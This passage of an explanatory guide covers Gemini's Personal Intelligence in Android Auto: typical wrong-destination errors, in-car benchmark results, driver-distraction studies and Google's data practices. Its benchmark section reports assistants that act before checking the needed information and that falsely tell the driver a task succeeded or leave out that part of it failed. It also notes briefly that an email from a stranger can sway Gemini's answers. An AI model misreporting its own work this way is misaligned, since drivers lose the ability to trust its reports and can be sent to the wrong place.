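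A user's purchases and bookings may also reflect someone else's tastes. Venkatachary described a user who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday and then gets suggestions for heavy metal concerts. Similarly, someone who books restaurants for a vegetarian partner could hear only vegetarian suggestions when travelling alone.

These mistakes will be hard for drivers to notice, because the restaurant is real, open and roughly where Gemini said it would be. The main signs are a long detour and a list of similar places. The answer is easier to check if the driver sets limits and asks for reasons: "Suggest three different kinds of restaurant that are open now and add less than ten minutes to this route, and tell me why you chose each one." The driver can check the detour against the arrival time on the map. A reason such as "because you often book vegetarian restaurants" would show whose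 tastes Gemini used.

Firm requirements are worth repeating in every request, even if the driver has already given them to Gemini. Google says users can correct Gemini with an instruction such as "remember that I don't eat meat", but that it sometimes misses corrections. In Venkatachary's example, someone says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google says ambiguous prompts make this mistake more common, and "no meat" is clearer than "usually", which leaves some room for a steakhouse. A driver with a serious allergy should ask the restaurant.

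### "Take me to my doctor's appointment"

For this request, Gemini needs an entry in Calendar or an email in Gmail, and then a route from Maps. Google says Gemini tries not to make unprompted assumptions about health but will discuss health information when the user asks, so it should accept the request.

Gemini could still choose a child's appointment from a shared calendar, or one that the clinic has cancelled or moved. According to Venkatachary, the model often treats a record of a transaction as proof that the event happened as planned, and can miss what came afterwards.

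Suppose a driver has an appointment at 3:00 p.m. on Tuesday at the Riverside clinic, 8 miles east of home and 20 minutes away. On Monday afternoon the practice emails to move it to 3:30 p.m. at its Hillcrest clinic, 10 miles west of home and 25 minutes away. The driver hasn't read the email, and the calendar entry still has the old time and place.

At 2:30 p.m. on Tuesday the driver says, "Take me to my doctor's appointment." Gemini uses the calendar entry for the old appointment, starts navigation to Riverside and says they will arrive ten minutes early. The calculation is correct for that appointment, and the whole answer matches what the driver expects.

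The time lost to the mistake depends on when the driver learns about the change. This table assumes that the average speed is the same throughout and that the quickest route from Riverside to Hillcrest passes the driver's home.

| When the driver finds out | Where they are | Total distance driven | Arrival at Hillcrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | At home | 10 miles | 2:55 p.m., 35 minutes early |
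| 2:40 p.m. | 4 miles east of home | 18 miles | 3:15 p.m., 15 minutes early |
| 2:55 p.m. | At Riverside's front desk | 26 miles | 3:40 p.m., 10 minutes late |

Gemini could have made this mistake in at least three ways, and the driver would hear the same answer in each. The new email might not have been searchable yet, the search might have returned only the calendar entry, or Gemini might have had both items and chosen the wrong one.

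Here it is better to ask a question before giving the command, because the driver also believes "Riverside at three" and hearing Gemini read it back wouldn't help. The driver could ask, "When and where is my next doctor's appointment, and where did you find that?" If Gemini names only the calendar, the driver can ask whether the clinic has emailed since making the appointment, which could bring up Monday's message. If Gemini finds nothing, the message may still exist, so it is worth searching the inbox for the clinic's name before leaving.

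Once the driver knows about the move, the safest request is "Navigate to the Hillcrest clinic," because Gemini then doesn't need to look up the appointment. Correcting the calendar entry is also sensible, but Gemini might not use the new version that afternoon.

### The car wash in last week's photo

Here Gemini has to find the right picture in Google Photos, work out which business it shows, and find that business in Maps. A readable sign or the photo's location would help.

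*Android Auto now includes Gemini*, from the car-buying site Carwow, reports a test in which Carwow sent its deputy reviews editor a picture of a fluffy white dog in a toy Lamborghini, and Gemini described it accurately. The test used only one picture, and Gemini didn't have to find it among thousands of others or identify a business from it.

A photo's location is where the camera was, which may not be where the business is. If the driver photographed the car wash's leaflet at home, the location would be home. If the photo came without a location, Google Photos may have estimated one. If the photo shows a chain's sign, Gemini could choose the wrong branch. On a Monday, "last week" could mean the past seven days or the calendar week that just ended. If the right photo isn't searchable yet, Gemini might use an older picture of a different car wash.

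Drivers have a good chance of noticing these mistakes if they took the photo at the car wash, because they know roughly where it is. For example, they would know that a 40-minute route is wrong if they passed the car wash on the way to work. To check before setting off, they could ask, "What is the name and street of the car wash in the photo I took last Saturday?" Including the day helps Gemini find the right photo, and the street in the answer shows which branch it has identified.

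### The coffee shop discussed yesterday

Gemini can recall a coffee shop the driver discussed with it earlier only if that chat was saved and the setting that lets it use past chats is on. A coffee shop the driver discussed with a friend by text wouldn't be in those chats.

A conversation with Gemini in the car might not be saved. A 9to5Google tester who tried Gemini Live in the car while it was still in beta hoped to continue the chats on other devices, but none of them had been saved to the account. The tester thought the account might be at fault, and Google may have fixed the problem since. A driver who expects to return to a conversation can check at the end of the trip whether it appears in the Gemini app.

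If the chat is missing, Gemini should say it can't find it. It might instead offer a coffee shop the driver often visits, or make one up. If the chat exists, it may mention several shops, including some the driver rejected. If Gemini names one of those, it has overlooked the driver's correction.

The driver can usually tell from the shop's name if Gemini has picked the wrong one. The driver can ask for the name before starting navigation, and give Gemini an alternative to guessing: "Which coffee shop did we choose yesterday afternoon? If you can't find the conversation, tell me." It is easier to save the place in Maps on the day and choose it from a list later.

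### What benchmarks show about in-car assistants

Researchers have tested language models on several of these problems, though not in Google's product. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), from BMW's research group and Augsburg University, simulates a car in which a language model acts as the voice assistant. The model has 58 tools for jobs such as finding routes, reading a calendar, sending email and opening the sunroof. It must also follow 19 rules, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the driver.

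The benchmark has 240 tasks of three kinds:

- In 100 ordinary tasks, the assistant has what it needs and must carry out the request correctly.
- In 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of information that the request depends on. The assistant passes if it admits that it can't do what the driver asked.
- In 50 tasks, the request is ambiguous. The assistant must settle the ambiguity by checking available information, such as a stored preference, and ask the driver only if that isn't enough.

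Each model attempted every task three times. The main score is the share of tasks it got right all three times, because a driver needs an assistant that works every time. The table gives this score for selected models on Kirmayr and colleagues' leaderboard as of June 2026. "Thinking" means the model worked through the problem before answering.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Something missing | Ambiguous requests | Average |
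|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 66% | 60% | 36% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 59% | 41% | 22% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 48% | 32% | 22% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50% of the ambiguous tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 28% in all three. GPT-5 solved 68% at least once and 36% in all three. One successful test in the driveway is therefore weak evidence that the same request will work next week.

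The most common fault was acting too soon. Kirmayr and colleagues examined GPT-5's failures on tasks that it solved only sometimes or never. It had acted before gathering the necessary information in about 80% of the ordinary tasks and 90% of the ambiguous ones. In an example on the project's website, the driver asks the assistant to open the sunroof but doesn't say how far. The assistant checks the weather but not the driver's stored preference of 50%, and opens the roof completely. Starting navigation from an old calendar entry without checking for a newer email would be the same kind of mistake.

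The models also reported success they hadn't achieved. In another example, the researchers removed the tool for opening the sunshade, and the assistant told the driver that the sunshade was open. GPT-4.1 made such false claims in about 40% of the failures the researchers examined on tasks where something was missing. GPT-5 was more likely to leave out that it couldn't do part of the job, which would be harder for a driver to notice.

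GPT-5 took about 23 seconds for each step, compared with about one second for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. A request can need several steps, so GPT-5 would have been too slow for most drivers even though it was more accurate.

Newer models and models with better instructions do better. In August, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *TRACE* that GPT-5.5 got 59.9% of tasks right in all three attempts. When they gave it a library of written guidance drawn from its successes and failures in earlier runs, the score rose to 94.5%. That score overstates how well it would do on new tasks, because the researchers had used the same tasks to develop the guidance. On a hidden set of tasks, the method scored 70% with another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and took first place in the CAR-bench competition.

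None of these scores measures Personal Intelligence. CAR-bench uses typed messages, invented calendars and tools that Google didn't design. The newest Google models on its June leaderboard were from the Gemini 2.5 family, at least one generation older than those in the Gemini app. The simulated driver also sometimes made mistakes, which alone lowered GPT-5's consistency scores by 6 to 9 percentage points in a separate check with five attempts per task. Google may also have added safeguards that the benchmark lacks. The results are more useful for showing which mistakes to expect than for estimating how often Gemini makes them.

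Two other benchmarks are less relevant because they test commands to the car, not tasks such as finding the right appointment in an inbox. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested four models, including a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on 30 commands for highways, intersections and parking, which the researchers spoke aloud. It compared the models' choices with those of a simple keyword program. The researchers treated this comparison as a measure of consistency, since the keyword program could itself be wrong. *From Intent to Action* (2026) has 202 scenarios that test whether a language model should authorize a spoken command.

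### What testers and drivers reported

No detailed test of Personal Intelligence in a car appears to have been published since the October launch. The available accounts describe Gemini in Android Auto before it had the feature.

Android Authority's *Gemini Live on Android Auto is brilliant — and very broken* (July 2026) is the most detailed account, and describes using Gemini Live in a rental car in Romania. On the way to the Turda salt mine, the reviewer asked what else there was to do nearby, and Gemini suggested a one-hour hike in a gorge. The reviewer went after discussing the distance, terrain and weather with Gemini, and the hike turned out very well. Gemini also understood questions that mixed English, French, Spanish and Arabic.

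Gemini did worse with personal data. It showed only a cursory knowledge of the reviewer's calendar and couldn't do anything advanced with emails or documents. Personal Intelligence is meant to fix this, but it may still be missing from Live chats, so the same test might go just as poorly today.

The reviewer also had trouble holding a conversation with Gemini. Every spoken direction from Maps ended the Live session, and it was hard to get Gemini back to the earlier subject afterwards. Live worked with the reviewer's Pixel 10 Pro XL but didn't pick up any speech with a Pixel 7 Pro, even after a restart. "Stop" and dozens of other phrases failed to end the chat, so the reviewer had to reach over and tap a button. But according to Google's instructions for the car, "Stop" ends a Live chat, and only the voice can start or stop one. Drivers can test this in their own car before setting off.

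Other reports are shorter and more mixed. When Gemini first reached Android Auto, 9to5Google found one German user calling it a "total game-changer" and others glad to be rid of Google Assistant's misunderstandings, but many people had problems. The site also noticed that Gemini could keep talking about a place after the driver had finished the task by touch. Android Authority collected complaints from Reddit that Gemini was slow, sometimes failed at navigation, calls and music, and talked too much, though asking it to be more concise helped with the last of these.

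In August, PhoneArena was still describing commands that failed and options that drivers didn't want. Its article *Gemini Live’s Android Auto rollout is hitting a serious snag* covered a bug that made Live repeat itself and could block navigation or media controls.

Android Authority retold the story of a Reddit user who couldn't get directions to a Tim Hortons and asked Gemini where the car was. That is a good question to ask when results for nearby places make no sense, because rewording the request won't help if Gemini has the wrong location.

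These complaints show what can fail but not how often, because people with a problem are more likely to post than people whose navigation started normally, and the writers didn't count successful requests. Many of the complaints also concern basic functions such as calls and music, which Personal Intelligence wouldn't necessarily improve. A driver who has trouble with ordinary navigation should fix that before relying on Gemini to find the destination as well.

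### Google's warning and the uses it advertises

Google warns that Gemini in Android Auto can hallucinate, and tells people not to depend on it for "critical information or safety-related matters" while driving. The warning is at the bottom of the instruction page for using Gemini in the car.

Google's promotional posts encourage drivers to rely on Gemini for many tasks. Kim invited drivers to turn their commute into "done time" by going through Gmail as they drive, and suggested asking for the address of that night's hotel. Google also advertised searching a crowded inbox for the location of a child's soccer game. The October examples also included a flight gate and a doctor's appointment.

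Google doesn't define "critical information". Most of its examples are errands, where going to the wrong car wash adds a few miles of driving. But a missed flight can cost hundreds of dollars, and a missed specialist appointment can mean months of waiting, so many people would call flight and appointment details critical. If so, Google is advertising some uses that its own instructions advise against.

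A driver can use Gemini to find information and then confirm it somewhere else. For example, Gemini can find a hotel booking, and the driver can check the address in the email before a long drive. Drivers have less discretion with "safety-related matters". They shouldn't depend on Gemini to decide whether a flooded road is passable, whether a new medicine is safe to take before driving, or whether a warning light means they must stop.

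### Checks that work

When Gemini has to choose the destination, asking a question is safer than giving a command. "Where is my next appointment?" lets the driver check the destination first, while "Take me to my next appointment" may start the route before the driver can check it. Asking first guards against the tendency to act too soon that Kirmayr and colleagues found. It takes one more exchange, so it is best done before leaving.

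A driver can check what kind of record Gemini used and how old it is by asking, "Which email did that come from, and what date was it sent?" A booking from March is more likely to be out of date than a reminder from this morning. Gemini also generates its description of the source, which can be wrong in the same way as the answer, so the driver has to open the email to be sure.

Before setting off, the driver can have Gemini read back the destination's name, street and town. The town matters most for chains and common street names. The map is a separate check because it shows the distance and arrival time for the place Maps is actually using. If Gemini names the right hotel but the drive is two hours longer than expected, Maps may be routing to a different branch.

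Reading an answer back works only if the driver knows something about the right answer. Someone who has been to the right car wash will notice if the wrong one is read back. They can't spot a mistaken address for a hotel they have never visited, so for unfamiliar places the driver should compare the address with the booking.

If Gemini gets something wrong, the driver can correct it aloud, preferably by giving the right detail. "The appointment is at Hillcrest, not Riverside, at 3:30" is clearer than "No, that's wrong." The driver can then ask for the destination again to check that the correction worked. Repeated corrections take attention away from the road, so after one failed attempt it is better to wait for a place to stop.

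To make a correction last beyond the trip, the driver can add a permanent fact, such as a diet or the name of a regular clinic, under Instructions for Gemini. If the mistake came from an old calendar entry, the driver can delete the entry, though Gemini may keep using it for a few days.

Important details are best checked while parked, against the original email or calendar entry on the phone. This matters most for flights, medical appointments, picking up children, and any plan that has changed in the past few days. The driver can then start navigation with the exact name or address, so Gemini doesn't have to search for the destination again.

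## What talking to an assistant does to a driver's attention

Google promotes Personal Intelligence in the car as a way to get tailored answers while keeping your eyes on the road. Researchers usually divide distraction into three kinds: visual (eyes off the road), manual (hands off the wheel) and cognitive (mind off the driving). A spoken request reduces visual and manual distraction because the driver doesn't have to type or find an email on a screen. But the driver still has to put the request into words, listen to the answer and decide whether it makes sense, which can add to cognitive distraction. A driver who is thinking about a hotel booking can brake late even while looking at the car ahead.

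### Studies of older voice systems

In the 2010s, psychologists at the University of Utah ran a series of studies for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring organization AAA. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) reported on 257 people aged 21 to 70, who each tested one of ten 2015 cars. They drove a 2.7-mile loop of suburban streets with a 25 mph limit while using the car's voice system to call contacts, dial numbers and tune the radio.

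In the Detection Response Task, a small red light flashed at the edge of the driver's view every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button on seeing it. Slow or missed responses suggest that the driver's attention is elsewhere. The researchers used this test and the drivers' own ratings to place each voice system on a scale from 1 to 5. Driving with no other task scored 1, and a memory test in which drivers judged sums as true or false while memorizing words scored 5.

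The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015) gives in-car voice systems an average score of 3.34 on its scale of cognitive distraction. The Chevrolet Equinox had the lowest score, 2.37, and the Mazda 6 the highest, almost 4.6. An ordinary phone conversation scored 2.3 on the same scale. Five days of practice at home didn't remove the extra mental load of using the voice systems.

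The best-known result is that drivers' attention could take up to 27 seconds to recover fully after they finished a voice task. Even with the least distracting systems, it took more than 15 seconds, according to an AAA press release on Business Wire.

These systems depended on set commands and often made mistakes, so 27 seconds may be too high for Gemini. Earlier tests by the same group suggest how much of the load came from errors. Dictating replies to messages scored 3 when a hidden researcher typed them without mishearing anything. Apple's Siri, which made errors and sometimes needed exact phrasing, scored above 4, and there were two simulator crashes while people were using it.

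Listening to messages without replying scored only 2. A human voice was no less demanding than a synthetic one, so Gemini's natural voice probably doesn't help much. Its better understanding of ordinary speech could make it easier to use than Siri was in 2014, but some of that advantage disappears if Gemini finds the wrong appointment and the driver has to correct it.

### The road test of Gemini

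The most relevant recent experiment tested Gemini Live in Android Auto on public roads. Google paid for it, helped plan it and took part in the decision to publish. Two of the five authors work for Google and the other three for Exponent, a consulting firm.

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 24 people, balanced by age and sex, from 32 recruited. Participants drove around Bowie, Maryland, following a map on the car's screen with its spoken directions turned off. They wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a device on the collarbone that vibrated every few seconds. They pressed a button when they felt the vibration, as the Utah drivers had when they saw the light.

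Each person did five tasks: following the map, making a hands-free call, asking Gemini a single question, having a longer conversation with it, and taking the same kind of memory test as in Utah. The map stayed on the screen throughout, so the glances in the table include those at the map.

| Task | Typical length | Vibrations missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
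|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map only | 5 minutes | 28.7% | 0.58 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| Hands-free call | 1.5 minutes | 43.1% | 0.60 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| One question to Gemini | 35 seconds | 44.5% | 0.70 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| Conversation with Gemini | Just over 2 minutes | 43.0% | 0.63 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Memory test | 6 minutes | 52.3% | 0.48 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

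Drivers talking to Gemini missed about 15 more of every hundred vibrations than when they were only following the map. A phone call has almost exactly the same effect. The effect didn't grow as the conversation went on, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes.

Monk and colleagues concluded that using Gemini takes about as much attention as a hands-free call, and that this supports its safe use in cars. The comparison with a call is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the vibration test is poor at distinguishing moderate loads, so it could have missed a small difference between Gemini and a call.

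Short questions also don't seem to be easier while they last, so their advantage is that they end sooner. People missed slightly more vibrations during a single question than during a conversation, and the difference between a single question and the memory test wasn't statistically significant.

The test conditions were fairly favorable to Gemini. All participants were 60 or younger, already used a voice assistant at least three times a week, and practised each task before the test. The route avoided highways, minimized traffic and had a maximum speed limit of 45 mph. When a student driver stopped suddenly in front of one participant, the researcher in the car paused the task until the participant was ready to continue. Unlike ordinary drivers, though, participants couldn't wait for an easy stretch of road before talking.

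### Does a phone call's worth of distraction cause crashes?

The conclusion about safety depends on whether hands-free calls are safe, and the evidence on that conflicts. In experiments, people on the phone react more slowly and miss more at the edge of their view. But Monk and colleagues cite several large studies that recorded people's everyday driving and found no increase in crashes or near-crashes during hands-free conversations. One of the Google authors also worked on some of those studies. The usual explanation for their finding is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving a bigger gap or going quiet when the road gets difficult.

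*Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* (Suzuki, Suzuki and Uehara, 2025) cites older research that put the crash risk during phone use at four times the normal level, with a similar increase for hands-free and handheld phones.

The recordings of everyday driving better show what happens when people choose when to talk, because they capture real crashes and near-crashes. They are less useful for judging a request made in the middle of a busy junction, since most drivers probably avoid talking there. The evidence therefore applies best to drivers who also stop talking when traffic gets difficult.

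### The US limits on looking away

Monk and colleagues judged the visual results against voluntary guidelines from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. The two main limits for a task on a built-in screen are two seconds for a glance away from the road and 12 seconds for all the glances needed to finish the task. An older industry standard allows 20 seconds in total.

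NHTSA planned to issue its distraction guidelines in three stages. It published guidelines for built-in screens in 2013 and proposed a version for phones and other portable devices in 2016. The third stage was to cover voice systems, but NHTSA had published nothing for them as of the Gemini study in January 2026. For lack of anything better, researchers apply the screen limits to voice assistants. Those limits cover how much drivers look away from the road, so an assistant can meet them regardless of the mental load it imposes.

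Average glances at Gemini were well under two seconds. Single questions also met the 12-second limit on total glance time, which at least 85% of participants must stay within. Longer conversations averaged 10.1 seconds of total glance time but failed because more than 15% of participants exceeded the limit. They met the 20-second industry standard.

The one weakness in the results for single questions was that drivers looked back at the road for only 3.9 seconds on average between glances at the screen. Earlier research suggests that about six seconds is enough to rebuild a picture of the traffic, and drivers looked at the road for longer than that in the other four tasks. They may have looked back so briefly partly because they had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini Live, and some tapped it again to stop. Starting with "Hey Google" or the steering wheel button should reduce how much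 drivers look at and reach for the screen, though the study didn't test this.

Looking away for two seconds isn't safe, either. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 cars in which glances of 1.7 seconds or more significantly increased the risk of an accident. An average glance time can also hide an occasional long glance, which may be the most dangerous.

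The times are easier to judge as distances. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres per second. The lower speeds in the table are the highest speed limits in the Utah and Gemini tests.

| Time | At 40 km/h (25 mph) | At 72 km/h (45 mph) | At 100 km/h (62 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds: an average glance during one question to Gemini | 8 m | 14 m | 19 m |
| 2 seconds: the US limit for a glance | 22 m | 40 m | 56 m |
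| 27 seconds: the longest after-effect in the Utah tests | 300 m | 540 m | 750 m |
| 35 seconds: one question to Gemini | 390 m | 700 m | 970 m |

A driver who looks at the screen for two seconds at 100 km/h travels 56 metres without watching the road. The after-effect of talking to an assistant would cover 750 metres at that speed, but the driver can be looking ahead the whole way and may just respond more slowly. The 750 metres is an extrapolation, because the Utah researchers measured the after-effect on 25 mph streets, where it covered about 300 metres.

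### What simulator and laboratory studies add

Bond and colleagues found that talking to an assistant was associated with steadier driving. In their study, 40 people with an average age of 24 each did three drives of about 15 minutes in a moving simulator. One drive had no assistant, one had an assistant that only played scripted remarks, and one had ChatGPT, which they could talk to whenever they liked. Each drive included four incidents, such as a child in the road or a car cutting in.

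With ChatGPT, people's position in the lane varied about 16% less than in either of the other drives, and their acceleration and braking varied about 15% less than with no assistant. These are good signs, but the study didn't measure where people looked or how quickly they reacted to the child. Smoother braking could mean they drove more calmly or responded less to the incidents. The drives also had no turns, and talking was voluntary. The assistant mishandled about 35% of requests, but most people preferred it to the alternatives.

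Answering questions seems to interfere with eye movements more than listening does. Suzuki and colleagues asked 30 people, who weren't driving, to move their eyes as quickly as possible from the centre of a screen to a target that appeared elsewhere. When they were answering questions, they took about 1.8 seconds in total to react, reach the target and hold their gaze steady on it, compared with about one second when they had nothing else to do. Listening to a novel made no significant difference.

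Most of the delay came from settling on the target. The first reaction differed by only about 0.02 seconds, so this evidence doesn't justify adding 0.8 seconds to a driver's braking time. The researchers also suspected that people hadn't listened very closely to the novel. A driver trying to remember a gate number may find listening harder.

The experiment closest to a Personal Intelligence request comes from the BMW group behind CAR-bench. In *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), 45 people sat in a car mock-up and asked an assistant to take them to a Mr Bergheim, who had emailed his address. The assistant had to find the contact, get the address from the email and plan a charging stop if the battery needed one. This took 45 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.25 kilometres. Participants made the request to an assistant that stayed silent for most of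 that time and to one that reported its progress every few seconds, both while parked and while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

The researchers expected the updates to be more demanding, but participants reported a slightly lower load with them and felt the assistant was faster. Silence may leave people wondering whether the assistant heard them. The result is useful to Google because personal questions take Gemini longer to answer. It is weaker evidence about safety, because participants steered with a mouse, the assistant never made a mistake, and the researchers measured how people felt instead of how well they drove.

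### Comparing Gemini with the alternatives

None of these studies compared Gemini with searching an inbox by hand. *Assessing the visual and cognitive demands of in-vehicle information systems* reviews the nearest evidence, road tests of two 2013 cars in which drivers called contacts and entered destinations both by hand and by voice. Drivers glanced away from the road more often and for longer when they used their hands, but they rated the voice systems as more work.

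Searching an inbox takes more reading than searching a contact list, so the difference in time spent looking away from the road is probably larger. Suppose a driver looks at the phone for a total of 20 seconds to find a hotel's address. At 100 km/h, the car would travel about 560 metres in that time, compared with about 160 metres during the 5.6 seconds of looking away for a single question to Gemini. Monk and colleagues' review also links looking at and handling devices to crashes much more consistently than it does talking. Gemini is very likely the safer choice for a driver who would otherwise pick up the phone.

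Parking first takes a few minutes but is safer still, because it removes all three kinds of distraction while the car is moving. Waiting for a red light is a poor substitute because mental distraction can persist after the light turns green, as AAA warned. Monk and colleagues mention red lights as a moment when drivers may choose to use Gemini, but they didn't measure attention after a request had ended.

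For a driver who would otherwise do without the answer, using Gemini adds distraction. Drivers missed far fewer vibrations in the map-only task, which is the closest comparison. Having an assistant also seems to encourage questions. In Bond and colleagues' simulator, where nobody had to talk, 40 people made 251 requests or remarks of their own, about six per drive. Some concerned the road, but 78 were random questions, such as what degree an astronaut needs, and only four were about the time or a schedule. Novelty probably explains part of this, so people may ask less once they are used to the assistant. Still, an estimate of Gemini's effect on safety should count these extra questions as well as the inbox searches it replaces.

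### Which requests to make while moving

No study has found a length at which a spoken request becomes dangerous. One question with one short answer, taking about half a minute, is a sensible limit because no other way of using Gemini met the 12-second guideline. The table applies this limit to the kinds of request Google advertises.

| Request | When to make it | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
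| "Navigate to the Hillcrest clinic" or "When is my next appointment?" | On an easy stretch of road | Single questions to Gemini kept total looking time low | What counts as an easy stretch |
| "What's my flight gate, and is my flight on time?" | Before leaving, or on an easy stretch if plans change | No direct test | Two facts are harder to remember than one |
| Comparing several restaurants | Parked | Conversations took nearly twice as much looking time as single questions | Choosing between places adds to the load |
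| Going through email and replying | Parked | In the Utah tests, replying was more demanding than listening | Gemini probably follows the same pattern |
| Correcting a wrong answer | Parked, if the first correction fails | Siri, which made errors, was more demanding than a system that made none | One attempt is a reasonable limit |

The advice to park before going through email conflicts with Kim's suggestion that drivers could get through their Gmail on the way to work. Gemini lets them do that without much looking or reaching, but it could turn a 30-second distraction into one that lasts most of the commute.

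Even a short request can wait if the driver is about to join a motorway, cross a junction or pass through roadworks, where quick reactions matter most. This advice is a judgement, since the Gemini test avoided highways and heavy traffic. It also makes sense to finish talking about half a minute beforehand. That margin comes from the 27-second result, so it may be longer than necessary with Gemini. If the traffic changes during an answer, the driver can ignore the answer and ask again later.

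Older drivers have reason to be stricter. The Utah researchers found that voice systems were more demanding for them, and the Gemini test included nobody over 60. People new to voice assistants also have reason to be stricter, because the test's participants had plenty of practice. Both groups can try their usual requests while parked, then use only the ones that worked the first time while driving.

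The advice to talk less may not apply to sleepy drivers. ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) describes simulated late-night drives in which people who answered an assistant's questions or repeated its phrases felt less sleepy and kept their lane better. The comparison was with tired drivers who sat in silence or just listened, so it doesn't show that talking helps someone who is already alert. A conversation might help a tired driver reach the next place to stop, but the driver still needs sleep.

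## Limiting what Google, passengers and strangers can learn or do

Google stores what a driver asks and what Gemini answers, and everyone in the car hears the answer. A stranger can also affect an answer by sending an email that Gemini later reads. Each problem has its own settings, which often don't help with the others.

### What Google collects

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers Gemini in both Android Auto and cars with Google built-in, so a question spoken in the car falls under the same rules as one typed at home. Google revised the notice on 13 October 2026, a week before the launch, and revised the attached questions and answers on 26 October. The storage periods are the same as in the August version.

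Google collects the driver's words, Gemini's answer, information from connected apps, and a record of the steps the model took. It can also collect the phone's contacts, call and message logs, and list of installed apps. Google doesn't use Gemini chats to choose ads, and says it would tell users if that changed. It also says it doesn't sell personal information.

Gemini always collects some location data. By default this is a general area, which Google works out from the internet connection or from the home and work addresses in the account. With permission, Gemini also uses the phone's precise location. Even if the driver has turned that permission off for Gemini, Android Auto can still share it, because Android Auto has its own location setting.

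Before saving a precise location in the driver's Gemini history, Google replaces it with an area of more than 3 square kilometres that has at least 1,000 users. The history still includes any places named in the conversation. For example, if Gemini says "Starting navigation to the Hillcrest clinic," the saved chat contains the clinic's name.

Gemini can also record by accident. Google warns that a noise similar to the wake phrase, "Hey Google", can activate it, and that a recording may begin a few seconds before it activates. In a car, the noise could come from the radio or from passengers talking. If Gemini responds, Google treats what it picked up like any other request.

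### How long Google keeps it

Personal Intelligence requires the Keep Activity setting, which saves conversations to the driver's Google account. Google deletes them after 18 months unless the driver chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. The driver can also delete any conversation manually.

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read some of the chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, wrong or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google doesn't say how many chats they read. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the driver deletes the originals.

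Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside company, but the text can still identify someone, for example if it includes an email with a patient's full name and the name of a clinic. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the company also takes steps to reduce the personal information in these chats, which is a weaker promise than removing it.

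When Keep Activity is off, Google still keeps each new chat for 72 hours. Gemini uses chats from the last 24 hours as context for its answers, and Google uses the remaining time to deal with faults and abuse. Reviewers can read these chats to protect Google, its users or the public, but not to improve Google's services.

Even with Keep Activity off, sending feedback gives Google the last 24 hours of chats, including any content from connected apps. Google keeps what reviewers read for up to three years. With the setting on, reviewers may also look at some of the user's actual Gmail messages or photos. Woodward asked people to give poor answers a "thumbs down", which is reasonable for a bad restaurant suggestion, but a driver might prefer not to do it for a wrong answer about a medical appointment.

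### What Google trains its models on

Google says that it doesn't train its generative AI models directly on anyone's Gmail inbox, Calendar or Drive, or on the pictures and sound in a Google Photos library. With Keep Activity on, it does train them on:

- the user's prompts and Gemini's responses
- information about how the model produced those responses
- the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini drew from emails, files and photos to answer a prompt, and any media it generated from them

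Google doesn't feed the whole inbox into training, but the third item means it can use the full text of an email that Gemini needed for an answer. Google explains that if an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file."

Woodward's launch post described the training data more narrowly, as "limited info, like specific prompts in Gemini and the model's responses". It didn't mention excerpts, although Venkatachary's paper, which Google published the same month, did. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* also noted this difference.

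Before training, Google reduces the personal information in these conversations or applies methods such as differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that the finished model is almost the same whether or not it learned from any one person's data. The protection depends on the amount of noise, which Google doesn't disclose. Google makes an exception for work against abuse or harm.

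Woodward gave a licence plate as an example of the aim. Google wants the model to learn that it can find the number when someone asks, without learning the number itself. That is sensible, since a model has little use for one family's plate. But Google also tells people not to connect apps containing confidential information that they wouldn't want used for training. Most people's email contains such information, so most people who followed the advice strictly wouldn't connect Gmail.

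Drivers who use Personal Intelligence can't refuse the training, because the feature requires Keep Activity, which permits the training. Google doesn't save temporary chats to the user's history or train on them, but these chats leave out personalization.

According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the Gemini tools inside those apps don't use a person's content to train AI models. That promise doesn't cover the assistant in the car, which comes under the looser rules above, although the similar names make the two products easy to confuse.

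### One email and the copies it can leave

Suppose a clinic emails a driver on Monday, 7 December 2026: "Your appointment tomorrow has moved to 3:30 p.m. at our Hillcrest clinic." On Tuesday, the driver asks Gemini when and where the appointment is.

1. Google saves the question as a recording and a transcript.
2. Gemini searches Gmail and finds the message. It is only one sentence long, so the "summary" the model reads could be the whole email.
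3. Gemini gives the time and place aloud, and Google saves the answer.
4. The driver says, "Navigate there." Gemini passes the destination to Maps, which stores it under its own settings.

The driver now has several copies of the information to think about. The dates below assume the default settings.

| Copy | How long it can last | How the driver can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The email in Gmail | Until the driver deletes it | Delete it in Gmail |
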